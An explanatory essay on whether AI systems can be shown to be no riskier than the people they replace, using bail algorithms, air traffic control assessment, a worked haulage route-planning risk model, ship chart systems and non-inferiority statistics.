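In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined this problem in 758,027 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm on some of the released defendants to predict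 failure to appear from the charge, the criminal record and age, then tested it on others.

Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and about 56% of those released failed to appear. These figures don't depend on guesses about what detained defendants would have done if released.

The comparison is difficult for defendants whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would release, because nobody knows whether they would have come back to court. The researchers could estimate this from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data, such as something the defendant said in the courtroom. The estimate would then be too optimistic and make the algorithm look better than it is.

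No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have failed to appear, which makes it hard to compare an algorithm's bail decisions with a judge's. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" gets round this by using the differences in leniency between judges, to whom cases are assigned more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. Suppose the algorithm then jails the 100 it considers riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those failed to appear, the algorithm ends up with 800 released and 75 failures, against the strict judge's 100. Every outcome is known because the comparison counts only defendants whom a judge released.

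The researchers found that the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges did. They also simulated a policy of ranking all defendants by predicted risk. This policy cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% at the judges' jailing rate, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Unlike the comparison between judges, this simulation requires estimating outcomes for jailed defendants.

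The comparison between judges can test the algorithm's choice of whom else to jail, but not its release of people whom even lenient judges would have jailed. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at noticing facts missing from the data. And a judge who also cares about violence or a defendant's family can look incompetent when evaluated on court attendance alone. The researchers checked several types of crime and found that the algorithm could reduce all of them, but they could not check every aim a judge might have.

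The haulage firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its planners refused orders they thought too dangerous, a test on past deliveries shows only how the AI system handles orders they had approved.

### Human baselines in AI evaluation

Instead of using workplace records, AI developers often give people and a model the same test. In principle, this leaves no outcomes missing, since both answer every question. In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed how well researchers do this. They drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 studies that contained human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots.

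They concluded that existing methods were "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Common gaps included how researchers recruited people, how they chose the sample size, whether people and models worked under the same conditions, and how uncertain the measured difference was. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of engineering knowledge and the human baseline is 70%. If the people were online workers paid by the question and forbidden to look anything up, an employer who sees only the two percentages won't know that the model outscored people no engineering firm would hire.

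A rough human baseline, from a small or unrepresentative sample, can show researchers whether a test is far too easy. A replacement argument informs a more serious decision, so its baseline needs to come from people who resemble the staff being replaced, working with their usual tools.

### Giving the AI system the person's examination

An employer could also ask whether the AI system would pass the exam that qualifies a person for the job, instead of using an error rate. This is attractive because society has already agreed on the pass mark. For example, two government agencies have developed a set of behavioural competencies for self-driving vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes, based on the assessment framework that British driving examiners use.

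Air traffic control provides a more developed case. Project Bluebird is a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic over the UK. Its researchers have built a simulation of the London Area Control Centre from data on more than 20 million flights. They have also developed an assessment called Machine Basic Training, adapted from the regulator-certified curriculum that NATS uses to train human controllers. Certified assessors watch an AI agent handle simulated traffic and grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination by the standards they apply to trainees.

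*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study in assurance, describes one such agent, a small neural network that learned by trial and error in the simulator to recommend turns and changes of altitude. The simulator, the agent and the assessment are real, but the case study's live trial, in which the agent advises a controller in London airspace, is a "plausible near-future scenario". The agent is still in simulation-based research.

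The agent's examination result is less clear. Early in the case study, the agent has already completed Machine Basic Training. Later, the only agents named as having taken the assessment are rules-based and optimisation-based, and whether the reinforcement learning agent should take it is still an open question. The pass may therefore be only part of the scenario, and it needs confirmation before anyone cites it as an established result.

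Even a confirmed pass by the Bluebird agent would be weaker evidence than the same pass by a person. An examination tests only a small part of the job, and examiners rely on what they know about people to judge the rest. They can expect a trainee who keeps eight aircraft separated to notice when the radar picture freezes. The agent learned from clean, complete simulated data, and according to the case study, an outdated flight plan or a gap in radar coverage might make its advice unreliable without any obvious sign. An assessor can also ask a trainee why she turned an aircraft left and find out whether she understood the situation or got lucky, but it is much harder to get a useful answer from the agent.

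Developers can also train an agent in the simulator used for the examination and adjust it until it passes. A person can cram for a test too, but usually can't take it nearly as many times. Repeated testing could become an advantage if the assessors kept their scenarios secret and ran thousands of them, since they would then learn far more about the agent's weaknesses than about any trainee's.

The larger difficulty is that passing the examinations doesn't establish a failure rate. The pass mark can be trusted for people because generations of controllers have passed, completed supervised training with live traffic and then built up a safety record. No comparable record connects the same mark to a neural network's later performance. A trial like the one in the scenario would begin to create one, because staff would log every recommendation and the controller's response. But it would have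 the same problem as the bail courts, because nobody would see what would have happened if the controller had followed the recommendations they rejected.

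## From failure rates to risk, worked through for route planning

Suppose the haulage firm has chosen its baseline and measured it well, and the AI system gets a smaller share of routes wrong than the planners do. The project manager is wrong to take this as proof that the system is safer. It could still do more harm if drivers notice fewer of its mistakes, if each mistake does more damage, or if the firm starts planning many more routes.

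### The harm formula

The risk of a single use is the failure rate times the share uncaught times the average harm. To get the total, the firm works this out for each type of failure, adds up the results (the Σ below) and multiplies by the number of uses:

expected harm = N × Σ (fᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ)

N is the number of uses in some period, such as routes planned in a month. For each failure type *i*, fᵢ is the failure rate, uᵢ is the share of failures that go uncaught, and sᵢ is the average harm.

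The following figures are invented. The firm plans 10,000 fuel-tanker routes a month. Its human planners get 40 of them wrong, and 20 of those faults are serious, meaning they could lead to a crash, spill or fire. Drivers catch 90% of the serious faults. The AI planner makes only 8 serious faults, but drivers catch just 60% of those. In the last row, planning has become so cheap that the firm takes on twice as many deliveries.

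| | Routes a month | Serious faults | Share that drivers catch | Uncaught faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human planners | 10,000 | 20 | 90% | 2.0 |
| AI planner | 10,000 | 8 | 60% | 3.2 |
| AI planner, twice the routes | 20,000 | 16 | 60% | 6.4 |

On the same number of routes, the AI planner makes 60% fewer serious faults than the planners, but the number that go uncaught is 60% higher. To match the planners on uncaught faults, it would have to make no more than 5 serious faults, or drivers would have to catch 75% of the 8 it makes.

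The manager might object that the last row counts the firm's growth against the AI planner. Human planners with 20,000 routes would have left 4.0 faults uncaught, so growth accounts for 2.0 of the increase and the AI planner for the other 2.4. That division is fair, but the firm would not have doubled its deliveries if it had still been paying people to plan them. A customer choosing a haulier for one delivery cares about the risk per route, while people who live beside the main road care about the total. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general point that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale.

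The unit of exposure can also change the result. Suppose the planners' routes average 50 miles and the AI planner's average 80, because it uses motorways more. If both then leave 4 faults uncaught per million miles, the AI planner looks no worse per mile, but each delivery has become riskier, and the firm's job is to deliver fuel. Miles are a misleading unit here because the choice of route determines how many are driven.

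### Why drivers catch fewer of the AI planner's faults

Equally careful drivers might catch 90% of one planner's faults but only 60% of another's if more of the second planner's faults are subtle. Suppose drivers catch 95% of obvious faults, such as a route to the wrong town, and 45% of subtle ones, such as a sensible-looking route over a bridge with a weight limit.

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Faults that drivers catch | Uncaught faults |
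|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human planners | 18 | 2 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| AI planner | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The whole difference in the catch rate comes from the mix of faults. The number of subtle faults also matters, because the AI planner makes more of them than the planners did. If it had eliminated the obvious faults and still made just 2 subtle ones, drivers would have caught only 45% of its faults, but only 1.1 would have gone uncaught. The firm therefore has to look at the number of uncaught faults, because a falling catch rate is not a bad sign in itself.

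Research on automated checking supports the assumption that subtle faults are harder to catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors of varying severity into scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, and the strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest. Drivers checking routes may differ from software checking papers, but they are unlikely to find subtle faults easier to catch than blatant ones.

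Drivers may also check less once they learn that the AI planner is usually right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-written financial briefs and could look up figures in company accounts, which took a stated amount of time. The model checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were common. It caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup and all of them with nine. The paper acknowledges that this isn't direct evidence about people. But if drivers behave the same way, a lower failure rate will itself reduce the share of faults they catch, so the firm can't lower the failure rate in the formula and assume that the other numbers stay fixed.

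An experiment with airline pilots shows how a computer's suggestion can influence even someone who checks it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots one of three versions of a planning tool and asked them to reroute flights around bad weather. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer favoured a route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose this route, compared with four of the ten who received it as an automatic suggestion.

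Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives in detail rather than simply accepting what they were given. Several rejected the better route because of some turbulence near the end, then fell back on the computer's suggestion without examining its dangers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That claim is too strong, because each group had only ten pilots and a difference of one against four could easily be chance. The pilots' reasoning, which they spoke aloud as they worked, is better evidence than the count.

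In another scenario, though, the suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than the northern route. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north. So the same tool can improve ordinary decisions and also make a bad one more likely in the rare case where its model of the world is wrong.

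### Severity

So far, every uncaught fault has counted the same. Now suppose that most of them damage a lorry and a bridge, at a cost of £20,000, while a few put a tanker somewhere it can start a major fire, at a cost of £2 million. The table shows the planners and two possible AI planners, each of which leaves 3.2 faults uncaught in 10,000 routes.

| | Uncaught £20,000 faults | Uncaught £2 million faults | Expected harm |
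|---|---|---|---|
| Human planners | 1.9 | 0.1 | £238,000 |
| AI planner A | 3.19 | 0.01 | £83,800 |
| AI planner B | 3.0 | 0.2 | £460,000 |

Planner A is much safer than the people it replaces, even though more of its faults go uncaught, while Planner B is much more dangerous. At 10,000 routes a month, B would cause a major fire about every five months and A about every eight years. A firm that tried either for a month would probably see no fire and could not tell which planner it had.

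How much harm a routing mistake does depends partly on the planner's choices. A planner who knows that a road passes a school may avoid it with a full tanker and use it with an empty one. If the AI system's instructions penalise every broken restriction equally, the system has no reason to be more careful where a mistake would do more harm. The firm could set different penalties for different roads, but someone first has to know where mistakes would do more harm and write that down.

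### One map error, 300 routes

A human planner who misremembers a bridge's weight limit misroutes only the lorries on his own list. If an update deletes that limit from the AI planner's map, every route that uses the bridge is wrong at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault produces many failures because every copy of the system shares it.

Suppose the deletion affects 300 routes in a day and drivers catch the usual 60% of the faults. That leaves 120 tankers crossing a bridge that may not hold them. If this happens once in ten years, it adds an average of 1.0 uncaught faults a month, raising the AI planner's total from 3.2 to 4.2. Its failure rate rises from 8 to 10.5 per 10,000 routes, which is still about half the human planners' rate of 20. A manager who looked only at the long-run failure rate would therefore see little sign that the firm had had its worst day ever.

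The 60% is also doubtful on such a day, because the drivers would no longer catch the error independently of one another. If a sign at the bridge still shows the limit, the first driver to arrive can ring the depot and almost nobody will cross, but if the sign has gone too, nearly everybody will. The harm may not simply add up either, since the hundredth tanker is more likely than the first to bring down a weakened bridge.

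Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that a backup system will fail independently of the main one because it is built differently. The backup probably makes the combined system safer, but it is very hard to show by how much. They also want assessors to consider how suppliers distribute updates, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

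The firm can at least repair a shared fault everywhere at once. Correcting the map fixes the next day's routes, whereas forty planners with the same wrong belief would each have to learn the correct limit. So the size of a common-cause failure depends heavily on how quickly someone notices it.

### Where the numbers would come from

The firm can get the number of routes from its order records, but it also needs to forecast how many it will plan once planning is cheap. Insurance claims can supply the average cost of hitting a bridge. They are much less useful for tanker fires, because those are so rare, so the firm would need an engineering estimate of the worst case.

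The failure rate and the share of failures that drivers don't catch are harder to find. A log of the routes that drivers changed contains only the faults they caught, mixed with changes made for other reasons, such as roadworks or lunch breaks. If drivers stop checking the routes, the log gets shorter and the AI planner appears to have improved.

A second check can correct for this. Suppose that, over 100,000 routes, drivers log 48 serious faults. An auditor goes through the same routes without seeing the log and finds 40 serious faults, of which drivers had caught 24. If the auditor's 40 are a fair sample of all serious faults, drivers catch 60% of them. The 48 they logged are then 60% of about 80 faults in all, or 8 per 10,000 routes. But if the auditor and the drivers tend to overlook the same subtle faults, the true number is higher and the drivers' catch rate is lower.

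Planting known faults avoids having to guess how many faults there are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A missing weight limit is a similar fault, because nothing on the route sheet looks wrong.

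The haulage firm could plant faults in a simulator, or in real route sheets if a supervisor stopped the lorry before it left the yard. The planted faults would have to resemble those the AI planner makes. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how the errors planted in that study compare with those in real papers, and did not measure false alarms. The firm should measure false alarms, because a driver who rejected every route would catch every fault.

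These methods provide little information about the risk from a corrupted map. To estimate that risk, the firm could corrupt a test copy of the map and count how many bad routes the AI planner produces before anyone notices.

### Electronic charts at sea

On most large ships, an electronic chart display and information system, or ECDIS, has replaced paper charts. It shows the ship's position continuously, whereas officers used to take bearings and plot them by hand. It can also check a planned route for dangers. Officers still plan the route, and the master can still refuse it.

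That power to refuse helps little if nobody uses it. The accident report *MV Ovit* (2022) describes a chemical tanker that ran aground in the Dover Strait in September 2013 while following a route across a sandbank. A junior officer had planned the route, the master had not checked it, and the system's audible alarm did not work. The harm was slight because the ship was carrying vegetable oil and refloated on the tide. The same failures on a ship full of crude oil could have caused a disaster.

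Groundings of this kind since 2008 led British and Danish accident investigators to carry out a joint study, MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*. The full text, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, explains how several safeguards weakened. In busy waters the system gives so many alerts that officers disable the alarms, silence them, or accept them without investigating. DMAIB also cites a 2019 survey on bridge alarms in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

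The system's reliability has weakened position checks. Officers are supposed to compare the satellite position with an independent one, such as a radar fix. Because the two seldom differ, some officers regard the check as counterproductive. The officers who fully appreciate the reason for it have seen the satellite signal fail without warning or found gaps in the chart data. This is strong evidence that a system's reliability can reduce the share of its faults that people catch.

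More automatic checking won't necessarily help. Voyager Worldwide's *Navigating a new course with ECDIS*, a supplier's summary of the study, reports that automatic route checks produce so many alerts that planners ignore them or risk missing a critical one among the trivial ones.

This evidence doesn't show whether ships run aground less often than they did with paper charts. Officers consider real-time positioning the system's biggest contribution to safety, and they may well be right. *From Paper to Digital* surveyed 154 seafarers, and most thought ECDIS made navigation safer, though many worried about training and inconsistent use of settings. But an opinion survey can't supply a grounding rate. Accident investigations can't either, because they start with ships that ran aground. A proper comparison would need groundings per voyage before and after the switch to ECDIS, adjusted for everything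 else that changed at sea in those years.

A crewless ship would have no one aboard who could refuse the route. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue that traditional ways of assuring ship systems do not suit autonomous vessels, partly because they rely heavily on human operators to reduce risk. Today's grounding rate, which comes from crewed ships, would therefore be a misleading baseline for a crewless one.

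### Route suggestions for airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan each flight's route before departure. At Alaska Airlines, they traditionally started from routes that aircraft had flown before and judged what a storm on the radar might do, according to Skift (2021). The airline now uses Flyways AI, a program that predicts weather and traffic and suggests routes. Flyways has taken over part of the search for a good route, but the dispatcher still chooses the route. In 2021, dispatchers copied the suggestions they liked into the airline's existing planning system, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved.

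Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in a six-month trial, Flyways found possible savings on 64% of the airline's mainline flights and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. The other 68% weren't necessarily unsafe, since a dispatcher might refuse a route because of turbulence, because it saves only a minute, or because there is no time to look at it. An article titled *Alaska Airlines* describes a Flyways prompt for dispatchers to explain why they dismissed a suggestion. If the airline kept those answers, they would be much more useful for estimating a failure rate than the acceptance figure.

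The published benefits are savings in fuel and time. Alaska Airlines credits Flyways with saving over 1.2 million gallons of fuel in a year, and with cutting fuel use by three to five per cent on flights longer than four hours. The airline also describes the routes as safe, but these figures don't compare safety before and after it adopted Flyways. Fatal accidents are so rare that one airline could hardly measure a change in their rate. It could instead compare how often less serious events happen per thousand flights, such as encounters with severe turbulence or diversions for low fuel.

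It would also have to account for the routes being new. An Alaska manager told Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times* that many of them "never existed before" and would take a person 30 or 40 minutes to devise. The savings come from this novelty, but it also makes the safety record of the old routes only partly relevant.

The airline has a practical reason to be cautious about replacement. The same manager told Skift that the airline avoided needing regulatory approval because Flyways only supports decisions, and that dispatchers could do their jobs if the suggestions stopped. An airline that began accepting the suggestions automatically would lose both justifications.

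Common-cause failure could also become more important. WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that Delta and United now work with the company behind Flyways, and that the FAA has given it an $875 million contract to build a system for all US airspace. Shared predictions could prevent some of the conflicts that arise when dispatchers plan flights in isolation, but one wrong storm forecast could send aircraft from several airlines towards the same gap in the weather. FAA officials say the system is meant to help air traffic controllers, not replace them, and controllers who keep aircraft apart would limit the harm from such a mistake.

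### Satnavs on the road

For most motorists, a satnav has replaced a paper map or a passenger with an atlas. The driver can refuse any instruction, but must first recognise that it is wrong. In 2022 a man in Hickory, North Carolina, died after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that people had already reported the collapse to the company.

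The case shows why it is difficult to assign blame to navigation software. Either an accurate map or a barrier across the road might have saved the man. In the formula, the map determined the failure rate, and the missing barrier increased the share of failures that went uncaught. Any other driver using the same map could have made the same mistake.

Counting such deaths wouldn't show whether satnavs have made driving safer or more dangerous. People with paper maps also took wrong roads, and some crashed while reading the map. A useful comparison would need to record how drivers chose their routes before and after satnavs came into use, including the many trips on which a satnav kept someone away from danger. For lorries, it would also need to separate satnavs that account for a vehicle's height from those meant for cars.

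### When the argument holds for route planning

The haulage firm can make a good replacement argument if it limits the consequences of a bad route, keeps an effective check that doesn't depend on the AI planner, and builds a long record of comparable routes.

It could limit the consequences by restricting the AI planner to roads that engineers have approved for fuel tankers. Bloomfield and Rushby call a region of operation in which a system stays safe a viability domain, and point out that engineers can enforce its boundaries without understanding everything that happens inside. If the restriction prevented the £2 million fires, the AI planner's 3.2 uncaught faults would cost £64,000 a month, compared with £238,000 for the human planners. Even with twice as many routes, the cost would be £128,000. The AI planner would then be safer, even though drivers catch a smaller share of its faults.

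If the firm can't rule out the fires, it needs a better check. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a simple, thoroughly tested guard for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Route planning is such a task, because comparing a route's bridges with a list of weight limits is easier than finding a good route among thousands. Suppose a guard stops 6 of the AI planner's 8 faults and drivers catch 45% of the remaining 2, which are likely to be subtle. Then 1.1 faults go uncaught, fewer than the planners' 2.0. If the firm doubles its number of routes, 2.2 go uncaught and the advantage in total harm disappears.

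The guard has to use a separate source of map data, or it will miss the deleted weight limit too. It also needs to give few false alarms, or staff will treat it as ships' officers treat their depth alarms. Somebody has to keep testing the drivers with planted faults, because a catch rate measured in the first month may not last. Growth particularly threatens the catch rate if a supervisor reviews every route. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on oversight of AI output, describes how overworked reviewers keep approving submissions, so the institution still appears to function from the outside. Drivers are less exposed to this because each still checks one route at a time, but they need to be able to refuse a route without losing a day's pay.

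The firm can start recording comparable routes before the AI planner takes over. It could have both the AI planner and the human planners plan every order, use only the human planners' routes, and compare the two sets. That would give a failure rate, but not the share of failures that drivers catch, because nobody would drive the AI planner's routes. The firm would then need a period of supervised use on the same kinds of orders and roads, long enough to reveal rare faults. Changing the map supplier or making a major update to the AI planner would make part of the record out of date, because those routes would have come from a different system.

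## How much evidence a "no worse" claim needs

Premise 4 requires the AI system's risk to be no higher than its predecessor's, within a stated margin and with stated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want assessors to judge, in every assurance case, how safe the system is and how confident they can be about that. Assessors who claim 95% confidence should expect to be wrong about one time in twenty.

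The calculations below mostly count failures. The same methods work for uncaught failures, but those are rarer, so the firm needs more data.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the haulage firm's planners and its AI system each plan 1,000 comparable routes. The planners get 4 wrong and the AI system 8. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The difference is not significant by the usual standards, and the project manager reports that the trial found no significant difference.

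The report is accurate, but it doesn't show that the AI system is no worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 fewer bad routes per thousand to about 11 more, so the AI system could be slightly better than the planners or nearly four times as bad. "No significant difference" would have been even easier to obtain with a smaller trial, so a manager who relies on that phrase has a reason to test as little as possible.

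A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the AI system is worse by at least the margin δ, and the firm needs enough evidence to reject that assumption:

starting assumption: AI failure rate − human failure rate ≥ δ

claim to establish: AI failure rate − human failure rate < δ

Medical researchers use this test when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. Under the US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference and claim non-inferiority only if its unfavourable end falls short of the margin. Because only one end counts, this is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so an AI system that was worse by exactly δ would pass about one time in forty. With a margin of 1 bad route per thousand, the firm's AI system fails because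 the unfavourable end of its interval is 11.

Two of the results the FDA describes are easy to misread. In the first, two treatments have identical average results, but the trial is too small, and the interval too wide, to establish non-inferiority. In the second, a treatment passes even though the trial shows it is worse. If the interval for the AI system ran from 0.2 to 0.8 extra bad routes per thousand, the system would meet a margin of 1 but still be demonstrably worse than the planners. The firm should then tell its directors that the system is worse by a tolerable amount, which is not what most people understand by "no worse".

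### Justifying the margin

The firm has to fix δ before it sees the data, because afterwards it could choose a margin just wide enough for the system to pass. The European Medicines Agency recommends writing the margin into the trial protocol and requires a justification on clinical and statistical grounds. It also says that no rule can cover every clinical situation. A draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comments until 31 May 2026, is due to replace that guidance.

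Drug regulators have a natural upper limit for the margin, which is the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo. A new drug that fell short of the existing one by more than this would be worse than a placebo. Regulators usually choose a smaller margin to preserve a good part of the benefit. The haulage firm has no equivalent limit, because nobody knows how many lorries would hit bridges if no one planned their routes.

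The margin can instead be based on the harm it would permit. At 10,000 routes a month, a margin of 1 per thousand permits 10 extra bad routes a month. The directors should decide whether they would accept those 10, considering how many of them drivers would catch and how much harm the rest would do. A margin as small as half a percentage point would let the system fail 1.5 times as often as humans who fail 1% of the time, and over fifty times as often as humans who fail 0.01% of the time.

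The FDA's guidance treats a non-inferiority trial as a way to show that a new drug works at all. Such a trial doesn't establish that the drug is as effective as the old one, and the guidance makes no recommendations about using such trials to evaluate a drug's safety. A replacement argument can use the same arithmetic, but it needs its own reasons for the margin.

The test must also be able to reveal a difference, which drug regulators call assay sensitivity. If the firm tried only easy orders, both the planners and the AI system would get almost everything right, and so would a much worse planner. The firm could avoid this by including difficult orders that an older version of the software is known to get wrong.

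### How many cases

The usual approximate formula for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)] / (δ − (a − h))²

Here *h* is the human failure rate and *a* is the AI system's true failure rate, which the firm has to guess in advance. For a one-sided 2.5% test, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability that the system will pass if the guess is right. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

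With a 1% failure rate on both sides and a margin of half a percentage point:

n = 7.85 × 0.0198 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200 in each group

With a failure rate of 0.01% and a margin of 0.005 percentage points, n is about 628,000. In both cases, the margin is half the human rate and the firm should expect about 62 failures in each group. The information comes from failures, so when they are a hundred times rarer, the test has to be about a hundred times larger.

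The result is also very sensitive to how good the AI system really is. The human rate in this table is 1% and the margin is half a point:

| AI system's true failure rate | Cases needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,900 |
| 1.0% | 6,200 |
| 1.2% | 19,000 |

A developer with a clearly better system can therefore prove "no worse" with fairly little testing. A developer whose system only matches the predecessor needs much more, and at 80% power still has a one-in-five chance of failing to prove it. Raising the power to 90% would take about 8,300 cases in each group.

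### When nothing goes wrong

The formula is unreliable when a test produces only a handful of failures, and a test may produce none. A clean record still puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent routes all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

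p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, fifty routes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, which is fifteen times the planners' rate of 4 in a thousand.

In the tanker example, the human planners left 2 uncaught faults per 10,000 routes. To show with 95% confidence that the AI planner leaves no more, the firm needs 3/0.0002 = 15,000 routes without an uncaught fault, or about six weeks of work. That assumes the firm would notice every such fault. If its monitoring would find only 60% of them, the firm needs 25,000 routes.

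An AI planner that exactly matched the human planners would have only a 5% chance of completing 15,000 routes without an uncaught fault. To have an 80% chance, its rate of uncaught faults would have to be about one-thirteenth of theirs. The firm could plan a test that allows some of these faults, but it would need about 23,700 routes to allow one and 31,500 to allow two.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would therefore have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the researchers knew of no developer with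 that many cars at the time.

Proving that a system is better takes even more evidence. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a developer would need about 5 billion miles of driving for a 50% chance of showing that they were safer, and over 11 billion for an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people accepted a slightly worse result. If the limit were set 20% above the human death rate, the 11 billion miles would fall to about 2.8 billion, because the gap between the cars' true rate and the limit would double.

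These figures treat the human death rate as known exactly, but it is an estimate and it changes, so a full comparison would take more miles. More common events require far fewer miles. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

### When failures are too rare to count

Few developers can wait for billions of miles, so they look for other evidence. Each kind adds an assumption.

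Near misses are much more common than accidents, so the haulage firm could count lorries that had to turn round at a low bridge instead of lorries that hit one. This works only if the ratio of near misses to accidents is the same under both arrangements. If there is one collision for every fifty near misses on the planners' routes and one for every ten on the AI system's, the AI system could halve the near misses and still cause more collisions.

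Developers of driverless cars have often reported disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the rate of disengagements is not a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. As the software improves, they may trust it more and intervene less often when they should. A company judged on disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them, whether or not that makes the cars safer.

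Simulation lets a developer create many rare situations and weight the results by how often each situation occurs in reality. Suppose the AI planner fails on 1% of simulated flood routes and floods affect one real route in a thousand. Floods then add one bad route per 100,000. If floods actually affect one route in a hundred, the true figure is ten times higher, and running the simulator longer won't correct the error. The developer has to assume that these frequencies are right, that the simulator includes the situations that matter, and that the system behaves in simulation as it would on the road.

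The remaining approach combines test results with what engineers already have reason to believe. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Strigini, Littlewood, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor states only a limited belief that they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with that belief would give.

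In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that a driverless car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% belongs to a car only just more dangerous than a human driver. With no deaths during testing, their result comes to approximately:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The required confidence *c* is 0.95 and the prior confidence θ is 0.9. The human death rate *p* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of that. The assessor then needs 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of the RAND figure. If θ is only 0.1, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

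Most of the confidence behind the lower figure comes from the assessor's belief before the test. A car just worse than a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without killing anyone, so the test only roughly halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. The two 95% figures also mean different things. RAND's means that a car worse than human drivers would achieve the record RAND requires at most 5% of the time, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the assessor's starting belief.

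The argument then depends on whether 90% was reasonable. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and be verified by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a machine-learned component from the outside gives very low confidence, so a developer without such a subsystem will struggle to justify a strong prior.

A strong prior can also greatly increase the number of test miles needed after a death. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles, while one who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. This is because, in the worst case, the first assessor's 90% confidence is all in the car being almost perfect, and such a car would be very unlikely to have killed anyone.

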